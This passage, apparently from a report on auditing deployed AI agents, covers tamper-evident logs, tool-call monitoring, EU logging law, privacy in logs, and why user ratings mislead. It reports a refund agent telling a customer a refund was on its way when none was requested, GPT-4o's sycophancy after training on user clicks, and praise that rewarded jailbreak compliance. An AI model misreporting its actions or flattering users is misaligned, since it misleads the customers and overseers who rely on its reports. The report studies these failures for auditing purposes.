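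They fixed the rules for the comparison before doing 84 more runs of their 14 tasks with a model they had not used before. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It found no invented or altered text in any of the 84 original logs. It did find omissions in 15 of them, which were the gaps in SWE-agent's logging. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for days.

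What a second log can catch depends on where it records. In a further test, Dai and colleagues changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the agent's log received it. The log of model traffic therefore recorded the false pass too. The log of processes also contained the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. At the shop, a log of model traffic could confirm that the model received the words "already shipped", but not that the kettle had shipped.

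The shop could also falsify a second log if it controlled that log. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log exactly. The obvious outside record for refunds is the payment company's.

Matching two logs is easier when they share identifiers. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that gives every tool call a unique number and stores that number in the audit record, so that an auditor can match requests with records. If the shop sent such a number to the payment company with each refund, an auditor would not have to guess which of two $64 refunds was for the kettle.

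A mismatch still needs an explanation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a mail server delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent an email through an unlogged route, or a person may have used the same account. The shop can rule out the last possibility by giving the agent its own account with the payment company.

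Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three keep an append-only log.

### What protection costs

The cryptography itself takes little time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds to create a signature and less than 0.015 milliseconds to extend a hash chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop. By comparison, each model call in the kettle run took about two seconds.

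Aegis, the program that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) introduced in *AEGIS*, adds more delay because it also inspects each tool call before the call runs. According to Nian and colleagues, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. It would have added about 17 milliseconds to the kettle run, which had two tool calls and lasted 7.4 seconds. This estimate covers only the automatic checks, and the customer may wait for hours when Aegis refers a call to a person. Because the test used consecutive calls, it also doesn't show how Aegis performs when hundreds of agents use it at once.

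Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. That is only six calls, so the true rate for such calls could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, a shop whose agent makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would get 120 false alarms daily. The test calls were database queries, file reads and similar operations, so the false alarm rate for refunds may be higher or lower.

In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks, though attacks designed specifically to get past it may succeed more often. The results are good evidence that signed records are practical for a company, but they don't show whether an auditor could reach correct verdicts from those records.

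### Assigning responsibility when the log is missing

Sometimes an auditor has only a text, such as a report that several agents wrote together. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts which words its model chooses. An auditor with a list of all the keys can then calculate which agent's key best fits each passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

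The harder test was to find the agent that had caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from conversation logs and applied three methods of analysis. These methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4.2% of cases without the hidden signal, in 21.5% to 24.5% with it, and in 33% to 54% when the names were present. The signal preserves roughly half of the original accuracy, but about three in four answers are still wrong with it.

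This method can attribute text but not tool calls. It might establish that the shop's refund agent wrote a paragraph, but not whether the agent contacted the payment system. It also requires every agent to use a key from the start. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove or forge it. The calculation averages over a stretch of text, so one pasted sentence about a coming refund would probably be too short to attribute.

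### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both, so the Act would not require the shop to log the kettle run.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control. According to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, providers must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law,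 provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system, for the logs under their control.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles.

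A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply with the EU AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For products, the European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU product law offers equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so deployers would still have to keep logs.

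Zhao and colleagues criticize Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. A log could comply with Article 12 and still leave an auditor unable to confirm that a person approved every decision. Technical standards may supply some detail. In September 2026, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European standard was awaiting approval.

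Six months may also be too short for the harms that worry Chan and colleagues, such as hiring bias that nobody notices for years. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping compliance logs for one to seven years, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and debugging logs for 7 to 14 days. This works only if a company knows in advance which logs it will need for compliance. If the shop files the kettle trace as a debugging log, it may delete the trace before the customer asks about the money.

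Model providers keep their own copies for other reasons, such as detecting abuse, and often for less time. In 2025 OpenAI's standard period for keeping developers' prompts and outputs was up to 30 days, so a company that the AI Act requires to keep logs for at least six months has to store its own. The provider's copies are also of limited use as an independent check, because the provider may have deleted them by the time an auditor arrives in the third month.

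### Personal data and passwords

The arguments and results of tool calls are often what an auditor most needs, but they can contain home addresses, details of an illness a customer mentioned, or a database password. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and list possible remedies, but do not establish which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

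Four common approaches would have different effects on the kettle run:

| Approach | What the log keeps | Effect on later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The failed cancellation, without customer or order numbers | An auditor can see that the cancellation failed, but not whether the order belonged to the customer |
| Hashing | Hashes in place of the customer and order numbers | An auditor can check that buyer and customer match; a hashed price could not be compared with a $100 limit |
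| Tiered access | Everything, with most staff seeing only part | Readers with full access can run every check |
| Aggregate analysis | Totals, such as 31 failed cancellations in March | An analyst can spot a trend, but nobody can settle this customer's complaint |

Passwords are easy to handle because no auditor needs them and the software can remove them before it stores anything. AWS recommends removing personal data at that point too, since everyone who later opens or copies the log would otherwise have access to it. But data removed this early cannot be recovered, so auditors cannot check any rule that depends on it.

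Deleting a name from a record in a hash chain changes the record's hash, just as a forgery would. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by building the chain from hashes of the content and storing the encrypted content separately. The shop could then erase a customer's message without breaking the chain, and the erasure would get its own entry. An auditor could still tell that the agent had requested a cancellation and whether the software had allowed it. If the customer had kept a copy of the message, the auditor could hash it and check whether the result matched the hash in the chain.

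Hashing hides values poorly when there are few possibilities. The shop's order numbers have four digits, so an employee could hash all 10,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. The same attack works on hashes that remain after an erasure. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the people who read the log do not have the key. Even then, EU law generally treats the hash as personal data while someone can still link it to a person.

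Tiered access preserves the most evidence, but it also leaves the most data that a thief or a careless administrator could expose. Keeping only totals exposes the least, although a total of one may still identify a customer. Once the records are deleted, nobody can count anything that was not counted before. If the shop had counted only failed cancellations, it could not go back and count false promises of refunds.

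The shop could combine these approaches. It would remove passwords at once and encrypt messages and tool results. After a year, it would erase the messages and results but keep the chain of tool names and decisions. The log would then still show that the agent tried to cancel order 7316 and would contain no refund call, but the shop could no longer establish what the agent had told the customer.

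## What do thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reveal?

Companies that sell software for monitoring agents tend to think highly of user ratings. Databricks' *Collect user feedback*, a guide for developers, describes such feedback as "ground truth" about how well an application works, which is data scientists' term for answers they can treat as correct and check others against. There is a reasonable case for applying the term to ratings, since customers know what they wanted, while an engineer who reads the trace afterwards has to guess. Customers also rate real requests instead of invented test tasks, and their clicks cost the company almost nothing.

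But the customer in the kettle run clicked thumbs-up after the agent promised a refund that it never requested. If that click were treated as ground truth, the run would count as a success.

### From a click to a trace

In the simplest method Databricks describes for matching a rating with its trace, the shop's server sends the trace's identifier to the customer's browser along with the agent's answer. When the customer clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the browser returns the identifier with the rating. The server then stores the rating with the trace, and can also record who gave it and any comment. If the answer appears word by word, the identifier arrives only at the end, so the buttons have to stay inactive until then.

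Datadog's *End-User Feedback*, the documentation of a competing product, requires each rating to refer to one thing: a span, a trace, a whole session, or something outside the log, such as an incident report. A thumbs-down on a whole trace doesn't show which step went wrong, and the customer usually couldn't see the steps anyway. References to something outside the log are useful for late complaints. If the shop had tagged the kettle run with order number 7316, it could attach a complaint about that order to the run a week later.

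Engineers mostly use ratings to decide which traces to read. They might filter for yesterday's thumbs-down clicks, open each trace and look for the step that went wrong. Databricks also suggests turning rated traces into test sets and using them to improve the model.

A rating can change meaning when it is logged. In one of Databricks' code examples, users see the question "Was this response helpful?", but the program passes their click on under the name `is_correct`. The kettle customer could tell whether the response was helpful but had no means of knowing whether it was correct. In an example from Datadog, a thumbs-down comes with the assessment "fail", although a customer may also click thumbs-down because the agent correctly refused a refund. A shop can avoid this confusion by storing the button the customer clicked and the question on the screen, and leaving the verdict to whoever reads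 the trace.

### Comparing ratings with outside judges

Testing whether ratings are ground truth requires a second judgment of the same messages, including messages that nobody rated. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports such judgments for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. BlenderBot 3 was weak by today's standards, and it chatted and searched the web but did not carry out tasks for its users. The results are therefore dated, but few companies have published data that allow this comparison.

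Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any of the bot's messages, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason. The researchers then had crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, judge samples of the messages as good or bad, using the majority vote of three crowdworkers for each message. The last column below is an estimate that applies the crowdworkers' percentages to all messages in the row.

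| User's reaction | Messages | Judged good | Estimated bad messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 461,640 |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 5,288 |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% | 12,518 |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% | 13,296 |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% | 1,532 |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% | 1,231 |

The four thumbs-down rows add up to 55,798 messages, of which about 28,600 were bad by the crowdworkers' standard. A thumbs-down therefore had a precision of about 51% as a detector of bad messages. The whole table contains about 495,500 bad messages, so recall was about 6%. Recall was low mostly because users did not rate most bad messages. When they did rate one, they clicked thumbs-down 84% of the time.

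Using the ratings to measure the bot's quality would have badly underestimated it. By the counts in the table, 48% of the ratings were positive, while the crowdworkers' verdicts imply that about 82% of all messages were good. Of this gap of 34 percentage points, 14 arise because users tended to rate worse messages; crowdworkers would have called only 68% of the rated messages good. The other 20 points come from users and crowdworkers disagreeing about the same messages, usually because the user disliked something that the crowdworkers considered fine.

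The crowdworkers could also be wrong. When a user marks a reply as off topic, a crowdworker who reads the conversation later may not know what topic the user had in mind. Xu and colleagues take the frequent disagreement as a sign that people find it hard to judge a chatbot's replies. The 51% is therefore a rate of agreement between two imperfect judges, and the true precision could be higher or lower. The low recall is a safer finding, because even if half of the unrated messages that crowdworkers would have called bad were actually fine, recall would still be only about 11%.

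Some users may also have rated dishonestly, since BlenderBot 3 attracted many people who wanted to provoke it. Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings often contradicted the predictions of a model trained on other ratings, then trained a classifier on the remaining ratings. It matched crowdworkers' unanimous judgements on 82.0% of messages, up from 80.7% before the removal. A classifier trained on crowdworkers' own judgements matched them on 88.8%. This suggests that most of the disagreement didn't come from a few dishonest users whom a filter could remove.

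### How many users click

About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users gave at least one rating and 19% of conversations contained one, but users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. A rating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the company counted users, conversations or messages.

Published rates from more recent systems are mostly lower. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that Google's developers rated about 200 responses (0.6%) from their coding assistant, Cider Chat, and that about 2% of conversations contained a rating. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of Asta, a set of AI tools for finding and summarizing scientific papers, rated fewer than 2% of its reports. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which hospital physicians used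 an assistant to search patients' records. The log contained 1,630 messages and 47 items of feedback, 25 of them positive. These systems mainly answered questions and retrieved documents, so customers of a refund agent might rate responses more or less often.

A low rating rate limits recall, even if every rating is accurate. If customers rate 0.6% of the shop's 1,000 runs, the shop gets six ratings. Even if all six were thumbs-down ratings on failed runs, they would reveal only 12% of the 50 failures.

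Asking people directly can produce far more feedback. In a trial of an agent that analyses patients' genomes, the researchers asked participants to submit feedback after each completed analysis. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 submissions for 111 conversations, a ratio of 86%. This isn't an exact response rate, because one analysis could span several conversations. The participants also knew they were in a study and that feedback was part of the procedure, so a shop can't expect customers seeking refunds to give feedback as reliably.

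A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also gives little information. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer, and says researchers rarely ask why users don't give more detail. Letting users choose a reason from a menu helps a little. For BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers agreed with 62% of the "off topic" complaints but only 30% of those under "other", so an engineer with limited time should have started with "off topic".

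### Why weighting only sometimes helps

Users choose whether to rate an agent's runs, so the rated runs are not a random sample. If they were, a few ratings would be enough to estimate the agent's quality. Letting users choose creates non-response bias, an error that occurs when people who respond differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, points out that different types of users rate at different rates, and that people who do certain tasks may be more critical. It therefore also uses a language model to judge whether the assistant completed the task.

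If the chance of a click depends only on something the log records, such as the topic, a simple correction works. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 runs of two kinds:

| | Runs | Satisfied customers | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 8,000 | 7,600 | 80 | 76 |
| Refund requests | 2,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,800 | 280 | 196 |

Although 88% of customers are satisfied, only 70% of the ratings are positive, because customers are less happy with refund requests and rate them ten times as often as delivery questions. The shop can see in its log that customers rated 1% of delivery questions and 10% of refund requests, so it can count each rating of a delivery question as 100 runs and each rating of a refund request as 10. The 76 thumbs-up clicks for delivery questions and 120 for refund requests then represent 76 × 100 + 120 × 10 = 8,800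 satisfied customers, which is the correct number.

Now suppose that dissatisfied customers are more likely to click than satisfied ones with the same kind of request. Of the 1,200 satisfied refund customers, 5% click thumbs-up, which gives 60 clicks. Of the 800 dissatisfied ones, 17.5% click thumbs-down, which gives 140. The shop still has 200 ratings for 2,000 refund requests, so the weights stay the same. The result is 76 × 100 + 60 × 10 = 8,200, or 82% instead of 88%. The weights correct for differences in click rates between topics but not between satisfied and dissatisfied customers, because the log doesn't record how satisfied the customers who didn't click were.

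More ratings of the same kind would not solve this problem. For each topic, the expected numbers of clicks are

thumbs-up = N × q × r₊

thumbs-down = N × (1 − q) × r₋

where N is the number of runs, q is the share of satisfied customers, and r₊ and r₋ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied customer will click. The shop knows N and both numbers of clicks, which leaves two equations with three unknowns. The 60 thumbs-up and 140 thumbs-down clicks are what one would expect from 1,200 satisfied customers, but also from 600 satisfied customers if everyone clicks 10% of the time. They would fit 1,500 satisfied customers too, if 4% of those and 28% of the dissatisfied ones click.

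Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to measure how much selection bias distorts ratings. They took about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, and generated artificial clicks. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. When the chance of a click depended only on the topic, the share of positive clicks was off by 2.5 percentage points, and weighting reduced the error to 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the share of positive clicks fell to 26%, and weighting raised the estimate only to 38%.

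Their remedy is to assume that satisfied users click roughly 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones roughly 2.5 times as often, while allowing for considerable uncertainty about both numbers. This produced an estimate of 55%, with a range from 38% to 72%. The range reflects that uncertainty, but it is too wide for a shop to judge whether last month's update improved its agent. The correction can also add error if the assumption is wrong. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the method was off by 12.5 points, five times as much as the uncorrected ratings.

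The BlenderBot 3 data fit the idea that people click more when something is wrong, since users rated about 7% of bad messages and 3% of good ones. But the simulation leaves out the kettle customer's problem, because its artificial users always click thumbs-up on good answers and thumbs-down on bad ones. Even with a perfect correction for non-response, the shop would learn only how many of its customers were satisfied, and that count would include the kettle customer.

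### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

People can also approve of a response that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 563,612 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The paper uses the term "disempowerment potential" for a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, decide for them whether they are a good person, or write every message they send to a partner. A language model labelled the severity of this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. When its labels were compared with a human's, more than 95% were within one level.

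Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether this concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But approval was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because these users, unlike those who expressed regret, did not know that anything had gone wrong.

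Sharma and colleagues attach several caveats to these results. Users chose whether to rate a conversation, and may have been more likely to do so when it went notably well or badly. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the passage that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The labels contain errors, and they mark potential rather than actual harm. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased. However, they found the same pattern across all subject areas, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because personal conversations get better ratings than programming, where users notice quickly when the code doesn't run.

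The results show that a high approval rate can occur alongside the problems Sharma and colleagues were looking for, so a company cannot use it to rule them out. The results do not establish that users prefer to be misled.

In the same data, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Anthropic released better models during that year, which may explain the rise, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. The share about software development shrank, possibly because better models gave programmers less to complain about, while the shares about several subjects that are more personal grew. An analyst who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether the assistant improved or a different group of people rated it.

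### When ratings become a training target

The problem gets worse when a company trains its model to earn good ratings. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their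 approval probably made the model more agreeable.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave these good results more weight than the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

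OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in A/B tests. If a company rewards a model for getting thumbs-up clicks, an increase in those clicks shows that the training worked, but not that the answers are better.

The episode does not show how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the days before it withdrew the update, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause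 it.

A shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. After the cancellation failed, an honest agent would have told the customer that the kettle had already shipped and that they would have to return it to get a refund. Many customers would like that answer less than "Your refund is on its way." If the shop rewarded its agent for thumbs-up clicks, it would reward the false promise over the accurate answer.

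### Failures that customers can see

Ratings are still a good way to find certain failures. OpenAI wrote, in the post explaining its mistake, that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The BlenderBot 3 data partly support this: about 51% of messages with a thumbs-down were bad, compared with 18% of messages chosen at random. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that when users add a few words about what was wrong, they can also point out faults that LLM judges often miss.

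Ratings work best when customers can see the failure when they click and have a reason to object. The shop's customers would notice if the agent answered in the wrong language, ignored half of the question, kept asking for an order number they had already given, or refused a refund that the policy plainly allowed. A handful of thumbs-down clicks on the same day might reveal that an update had broken the order look-up.

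A customer who was refunded $640 for the $64 kettle might well click thumbs-up, since customers have no reason to object to an error in their favour. But an agent that correctly follows a strict refund policy will get many thumbs-down ratings. An engineer therefore has to read the trace to tell whether a bad rating came from a fault in the agent, an unpopular rule or a late parcel. It also helps to read some traces with a thumbs-up and some with no rating, because an engineer who read only the thumbs-down traces would miss the kettle error.

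It also matters when the shop asks for feedback. The kettle customer clicked about 27 seconds after the agent finished its answer, too soon for anyone to notice that the money was missing. If the shop asked ten days later whether the refund had arrived, the customer would know, and an engineer could use the stored identifier to find the failed cancellation.

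## What can be learned from users who do not click?

Suppose that ten days after the agent promised a refund, the kettle customer opens a new chat and writes, "Where is my money for order 7316?" The customer clicks on nothing this time, but the message is better evidence about the first run than the thumbs-up was. People give implicit feedback like this whenever they repeat themselves, complain, undo an agent's work or give up. But they don't do these things in order to grade the agent, so each reaction has at least two explanations:

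| Reaction | Obvious explanation | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The agent misunderstood | The user noticed that the first request was unclear |
| Correcting | The agent made a mistake | The user changed their mind or added a new fact |
| Asking for clarification | The answer left something out | A good answer raised a further question |
| Praising | The agent did the job | The user is polite, misinformed, or pleased that the agent broke a rule |
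| Interrupting | The agent was going wrong | The user had seen enough or remembered something |
| Undoing | The change was bad | The user was only trying it out |
| Editing | The draft was faulty | The draft was good enough to be worth polishing |
| Asking for a human | The agent failed | The user never wanted to talk to a machine |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they came for |

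The rest of the trace often helps to show whether a user who left no feedback was satisfied. A customer who leaves right after the payment system confirms a refund probably is, while one who leaves after giving the same order number three times probably isn't.

### Recognizing feedback in a conversation

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 chatbot conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, a collection in which people compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They gave each message one of six labels, based on categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues: praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, asking for clarification, or no feedback.

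In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These shares are so high because Liu and colleagues define feedback broadly. They treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the plot fell short, although the user may have thought of the label only after seeing the plot. "Negative feedback" in this sense is therefore much more common than failure.

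Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for the six labels. People can therefore recognize feedback fairly well but often disagree about its type.

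GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, did much worse. When finding feedback in whole conversations, it had a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. By the paper's counts, at least 61% of the labelled messages contained feedback, so picking messages at random would have been about as precise.

Newer models do better, at least with programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages to coding agents into corrections, rejections, reports that something doesn't work, and messages without any pushback. On 100 messages that two people had labelled, GPT-5.4 chose the right category 74% of the time. It was right 83% of the time about whether a message was pushback at all, while the two people agreed on 94%. GPT-5.4's scores are accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall. Programmers can also be blunt, which makes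 messages such as "undo that" easy to classify.

Subtler signals are still hard to detect. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on conflicts that users leave implicit instead of openly revising their request. On average the models recognized 25% of these conflicts, and the best model recognized 53%.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers define pushback differently. Baumann and colleagues give "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message without pushback. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, a question that doubts one of the agent's choices counts as a correction. Baumann and colleagues count users who change their own requirements halfway through, whereas *SWE-WhatIf* counts a change of direction only if the agent's work prompted it. If a customer seeking a refund writes,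 "Actually, send me a new kettle instead," the message is pushback against the agent under Baumann and colleagues' rules, but probably not under those of *SWE-WhatIf*. A company should compare its definition of pushback with the one used in a published study before comparing the rates.

### Praise for breaking the rules

Liu and colleagues also examined what users had asked for before they praised or criticized an answer. They drew 1,000 user messages of each kind from both collections, plus 1,000 random ones, and used a program to score their toxicity. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read them and found that users tend to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many praised answers followed jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules, and the users were encouraging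 the model to continue.

The difference in toxicity was small. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so much of the praise there may reflect good answers to clear questions. Still, a model trained to earn praise could learn to break rules as well as to flatter.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group and were about as common before criticism as before praise, so users were not complaining mostly because the model refused.

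### Does the feedback help to fix the answer?

Even a genuine complaint may be of little use to an engineer. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once with the feedback and once from scratch. They then compared the two versions using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would be expected to like them. In LMSYS, the version written with the feedback scored higher in 48% of cases when the reward model was given the feedback, and in 19% when it wasn't. When they trained smaller models on the rewritten answers, using the content of the feedback helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, harder questions.

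Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback was useful and the judging was at fault. They extracted complaints from real conversations and removed those that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A model classified 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised 1,000 answers with and without the complaint. An LLM judged whether each revision resolved the issue and, in a separate test, chose the better of the two revisions.

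| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved with the feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Issue resolved without it | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback, where only that one resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

If these figures are right, a judge that compares two answers will often miss the improvement the user asked for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined revisions of answers with artificial errors and found that feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge seemed to favour stylistic ones.

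The results for the real conversations need caution for two reasons. First, the judge decided whether an issue was resolved by checking whether the revision addressed the complaint, but only one of the two revisions was written with the complaint in view. The first two rows therefore partly measure whether a model can follow an instruction. Second, the judge's verdicts were unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.24 in a manual check of 65 real cases. Those verdicts also determine which cases the last row includes.

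The artificial errors are better evidence because the researchers planted them and knew what a correct answer required. For these errors, the manual check gave a kappa of 0.81. The larger model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without, while the smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. These results support both the benefit of feedback and the finding that judges can miss it, though perhaps not as often as the 34% suggests.

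The feedback helped even when it contained no details. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate by 3.4 percentage points and the smaller one's by 10.3. A full explanation of the error added 9.3 and 31.6 points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues show that feedback is hard to identify in a log and that some of it rewards bad behaviour. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that complaints found in a log and confirmed as relevant often contain information the model lacked. This gives the shop a good reason to read customers' complaints when repairing the agent, but not to treat the number of complaints as a measure of quality.

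### Deriving criteria from rated conversations

Instead of deciding in advance which reactions matter, a company can try to learn them from its own users. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics). Microsoft describes its use on the web version of Copilot in *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*. It has three steps:

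1. A language model reads conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and extracts what in the users' own messages shows that they were satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. The model summarizes these reasons into two short lists of criteria, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. For Copilot, each list had ten items.
3. The model checks a new conversation, which nobody needs to have rated, against both lists and scores it.

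At the shop, the first list might include "thanks the agent and confirms that the problem is solved", and the second "gives the same order number again". Under a scoring prompt reproduced in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), the model must list the numbers of the criteria that the conversation meets and give a verdict, its confidence, and a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, giving a result between −100 and 100.

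Microsoft tested how well the method predicted users' actual clicks. It scored 77.4 on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4 scored 74.1 without the lists of criteria, so the lists added only about three points. They are more useful for explaining changes in satisfaction. If dissatisfaction rises, an engineer can see which criterion accounts for the rise and read those conversations. A reward model of the kind used in training scored only 17.8, which suggests that such models are a poor substitute for customers' opinions.

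The signs of dissatisfaction that Microsoft found included open frustration and switching topics after a mistake. The criteria need the context because a customer who moves on from the refund to the warranty may have given up on the refund or may consider it settled.

SPUR learns from people who clicked, so it may miss the ways other users show dissatisfaction. Because it predicts the user's opinion, it would also repeat the kettle customer's mistake.

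### Interruptions, reversals and takeovers

Logs from coding agents are richer because they can show what users did with the agent's work as well as what they wrote about it. SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The second figure is rough because Baumann and colleagues labelled the full data with a cheaper model that was right on 79% of the test messages.

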